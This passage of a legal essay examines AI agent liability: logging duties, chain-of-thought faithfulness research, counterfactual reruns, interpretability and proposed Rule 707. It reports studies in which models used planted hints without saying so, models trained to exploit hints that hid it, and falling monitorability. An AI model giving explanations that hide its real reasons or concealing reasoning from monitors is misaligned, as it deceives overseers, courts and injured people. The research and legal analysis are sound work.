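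In March 2026 the magistrate judge in the copyright case ordered two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). For part of 2025 OpenAI also had to keep conversations that its users had deleted. Neither the users who wrote those messages nor the people they wrote about were parties to the suit.

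An injury suit usually needs much less. The patient with the cancelled scan needs the log of one task, and perhaps a sample of similar cancellations with the names removed. A hospital can reduce the risk further by storing personal details separately from the list of actions and recording who opens them. It can also hash the personal details together with a random value, so that nobody can guess the contents, and put only the hashes in the chain. The hospital can then delete the details and the random value when the law requires, without breaking the chain. None of this justifies withholding logs from the injured person. Garcia's experience also suggests that trade-secret claims need limits when the record is a child's own words.

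Storage costs $73 a month, which is a weak reason not to keep a log. The larger expenses are building the log into software from several suppliers, protecting it from hackers and paying lawyers to review it. A small clinic would find these harder to afford than a large hospital would, which is a reason to expect the agent's maker to supply the logging.

Companies also have a reason to keep less, because a log can prove that they knew of a danger. Safety-filter results are the most tempting to discard. If a company saves a high self-harm score and does nothing, the score may become the most damaging document in the case, as the parents in *Raine* hope it will. Discarding the score makes the filter harder to improve but leaves less evidence. A legal duty to log therefore matters more for filter results and human overrides than for tool calls, which developers need to keep anyway to fix their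 software.

Makers also have some incentive to keep records. OpenAI could point to more than 100 suggestions to seek help only because it had the conversations, and the maker of the hospital's agent could show that the agent received the word "routine" only if it had saved the input. A hospital can also make complete logs a condition of buying the agent, which would give the maker a commercial reason to keep them before any law requires it.

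## Whether an AI system's explanation shows why it acted

In the hospital example, even a complete log did not show why the agent gave the word "routine" more weight than the doctor's "urgent". The patient's lawyers could ask the agent, which would generate a fluent answer, or read any reasoning it wrote before it moved the scan. Either text might be a faithful explanation, meaning that the stated reason matches what actually produced the output, or it might be a plausible story that has little to do with the real cause.

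"Explanation" can mean at least four things in such a dispute.

| Kind of explanation | Example from the hospital | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal account of the output | The agent moved the scan because the priority field contained "routine", and would otherwise have left it alone | Tests on the same model with the saved inputs |
| Reason stated by the model | "This scan is routine and can wait until Friday" | The log, or the agent's answers to later questions |
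| Designer's purpose | The hospital wanted routine scans to make way for urgent ones | Instructions, design documents, testimony |
| Justification for the decision | A patient with these symptoms can safely wait three days | Medical experts |

A product liability claim depends mostly on the causal account, because the claimant has to link a defect to the harm, though the malfunction doctrine sometimes excuses the claimant from giving a full account. Negligence is about people and companies, so a court would look at what the hospital and the agent's maker intended, what they knew, and whether they could justify the risk they took. In the B2C2 case, the Singapore courts asked what the programmer had known.

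In injury law, a model's stated reason for an action matters mainly as evidence of what caused the action, and its value depends on how accurately it reflects that cause. The one exception is when someone relies on the explanation and harm results. If a clerk approved a change because an AI agent had described a scan as routine, that description helped cause the resulting harm, whether or not it reflected the agent's actual reasons.

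Legal scholars were discussing these problems before language models were in wide use. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) suggested that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An expert can investigate all three without tracing every calculation or asking the model for its reasons.

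Ashley Deeks argued in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should work out case by case what kind of explanation to demand. This approach suits injury law, where negligence and defect claims need different explanations, but it depends on a steady supply of rulings, and many of these suits settle. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) compared some machine output to a witness's claims, which can be false or misleading, and proposed safeguards such as giving the other side access to the machine before trial.

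### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint pointing to one of the options, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

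When AI models used a hint to reach an answer, the reasoning they wrote out usually did not mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful. In a related experiment, researchers trained models with rewards for exploiting such hints. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

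The design is clever because the hint is the only deliberate difference between the two versions of a question, but it has limits. A model can often answer an exam question with little written reasoning, while an agent working through 50 steps may depend on what it has written down. The test can show that an explanation left out the hint, but not that the rest of the reasoning was accurate. Both models are also old now.

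Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with no clear relation to their size. Among the six kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, when the hint was a claim that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

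Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests several reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The grading method greatly affects the measured rate of acknowledgement. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this method found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9 percent. The keyword search counted any mention of what the professor believed, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was used to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Two experts could therefore give a jury very different figures for the same texts, and the lawyers would need to ask how each had counted.

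Young ran each version of a question only once. A model can give different answers to the same question even with randomness turned off, so some of the 10,276 changed answers may not have been caused by the hint.

A rougher keyword count found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the final answers may omit the hint simply because the models were told to select one option. In either case, a company that logged only the final answers would have lost most of the evidence.

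Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

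### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

If an explanation captures how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a patient who differs only in one or two respects, such as age. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

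If *a₀* is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *a₁* the share with it, the score is

*(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)*

If the second model is right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 84 percent of the time with them, the explanations have removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 20 percent.

The 18 models in the study, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11 and 37 percent on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations from other models that had given the same answers were less helpful, even when those models were more capable. This is good evidence that a model's explanation of its own answer contains information an outsider would not get from the answer alone, and a reason not to dismiss such explanations altogether.

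However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have looked reasonable to anyone who saw only the first answer, and a log of one incident normally contains only that answer.

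In another test, models edit an input to reverse their own answer, and researchers check whether the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the leading commercial models. The results need not conflict, because the tests measure different abilities. A maker that calls its model's explanations "faithful" in court should therefore have to say which test it used.

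The newest models may leave less reasoning to examine. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well a person or program can spot trouble by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

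Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measurements for each model, including a faithfulness score. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes all five, though each measurement has been published by at least one of them. Davies and Bearman also warn that penalising certain content in a model's reasoning during training can teach the model to hide that content without changing its behaviour. A claimant's lawyers might therefore ask in discovery both what the model's reasoning contained and how the developer trained that reasoning.

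### Changing one input and counting the results

An expert can use counterfactual testing to check a model's stated reason without trusting the model. The expert reruns the model many times with only one input changed, as in the hospital example.

Suppose a clinic's AI agent cancels a heart patient's check-up, and the patient has a heart attack the following week. The agent's written reasoning mentions only a clash in the doctor's calendar, but the patient's file contained a note from the insurer's software, "cover under review". To test whether the note affected the decision, an expert restores the saved inputs and runs the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it.

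| Inputs | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Note present, calendar clash present | 90 | 10 |
| Note removed, calendar clash present | 10 | 90 |
| Note present, calendar clash removed | 88 | 12 |

The first two rows show that the note had a large effect on what the agent did with this file. The gap between them is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The third row suggests that the calendar clash hardly mattered, so the reason the agent gave was probably not why it acted.

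A careful expert would also replace the insurer's note with a harmless one of the same length, as a control to check whether any extra text has the same effect. She would look for duplicates too, because if the insurer's warning appeared twice in the file, deleting one copy might change nothing even though the warning caused the cancellation.

These counts describe a hundred simulated runs, while the court has to decide about one real one. The log shows that the note was present and that the agent cancelled. The legal question is whether it would have cancelled anyway. Without the note, the agent cancelled 10 times in 100. Even if all 10 of those would also have been cancellations with the note present, they account for only 10 of the 90. The note therefore made the difference in at least 80 of 90 cancellations:

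*(0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.89*

That is well above "more likely than not", provided the reruns used the same model version, instructions and tool replies as the original.

A smaller effect would be much less useful. If the agent cancelled 20 times in 100 with the note and 15 times without it, the same calculation would show only that the note mattered in at least a quarter of the cancellations. The true share could be higher, but the patient would need other evidence to prove it. With a deterministic program such as B2C2's, a single run each way would have been enough.

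The test also leaves much of the case unresolved. The clinic may have told the agent to cancel whenever insurance was in doubt, in which case the agent followed a bad instruction. The insurer's software may have attached the note to the wrong patient. Rerunning the agent also cannot show whether the missed check-up led to the heart attack, which is a medical question.

### Looking inside the model

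A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts and how those patterns affect the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods that compare a model's written reasoning with these patterns, or with circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a step together.

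*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives a simple example of a plausible but inaccurate explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly. When asked how, it described the method taught at school, adding the units and carrying the one. The researchers found that the model had instead used two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit.

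In the clinic case, an expert might find a pattern in the model that responds to the insurer's note, and suppress that pattern while leaving the note in the file. If cancellations fell from 90 to about 10, that would support the counterfactual test and show part of how the note led to cancellations. The expert might also find that the model had treated "cover under review" much like a request to cancel, which would help a claimant describe the defect.

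Such evidence would be difficult to use in court today. The expert needs access to the model's internal numbers, which makers of commercial models rarely give outsiders. The suppressed pattern may also serve other purposes, so suppressing it could change the agent's behaviour for unrelated reasons. The Anthropic researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though researchers have improved such methods since.

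Researchers also have no agreed standard to check the results against. Young cites research in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. Training can raise a model's score on one measure, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that the gain may not carry over to others. An expert who relied on interpretability alone would probably struggle to give the judge an error rate under Rule 702. Interpretability is easier to defend as support for a counterfactual test, which anyone with access to the model and the saved inputs can repeat.

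### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, and proposed Rule 707 would extend the same requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works.

According to Proskauer, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed, to publish a first version of a rule on "machine-generated" evidence for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters found that term too broad, and the committee's redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. The new version requires reasonable notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

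The draft note says that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the output can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and studies that establish a low error rate. The draft would therefore allow a good track record in place of a causal account. A track record makes sense as evidence for a program that reads thousands of similar X-rays, but it is less helpful when the dispute is about why an agent did something unusual once.

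Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents replied that there was no problem to solve yet. The lack of rulings only weakly supports that view, because lawyers without a clear rule to invoke may not object.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a different concern, that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". The foundation's concern was reasonable for the first version, which could be read as letting parties do without an expert, but the redraft largely addresses it.

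Other critics wanted standards written for machines. A statement for the January 2026 hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), objected to applying "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms. But with separate standards, courts would apply one test to AI output presented by an expert and another to the same output presented without one.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might not cover an agent's account of its own reasons. It would apply only to evidence that would count as expert testimony under Rule 702 if a human gave it, and a clerk who explains why she moved an appointment is an ordinary witness. The rule would more clearly apply if the hospital asked another AI to read the log and identify the step that went wrong, then offered that AI's answer as evidence without an expert.

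Bellin's hearsay proposal, which Solum recommends, would probably cover both, and the existing hearsay exceptions would then apply. One exception admits a person's statement of a present motive or plan, but generally not a later statement about what the person remembers. For an agent, it might admit the reasoning written before the scan was moved and exclude an explanation generated months later for the lawsuit. This preference is sensible because the later text could not have influenced the decision. But the planted-hint experiments show that reasoning written beforehand can be unfaithful too.

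Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of public comment until it had heard from technical experts, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that an October symposium would examine whether the rule was needed. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. For now, a party that wants to keep an agent's stated reason from a federal jury has to rely on the general rules, for instance by arguing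 that the stated reason has too little value as evidence to justify the risk of misleading jurors.
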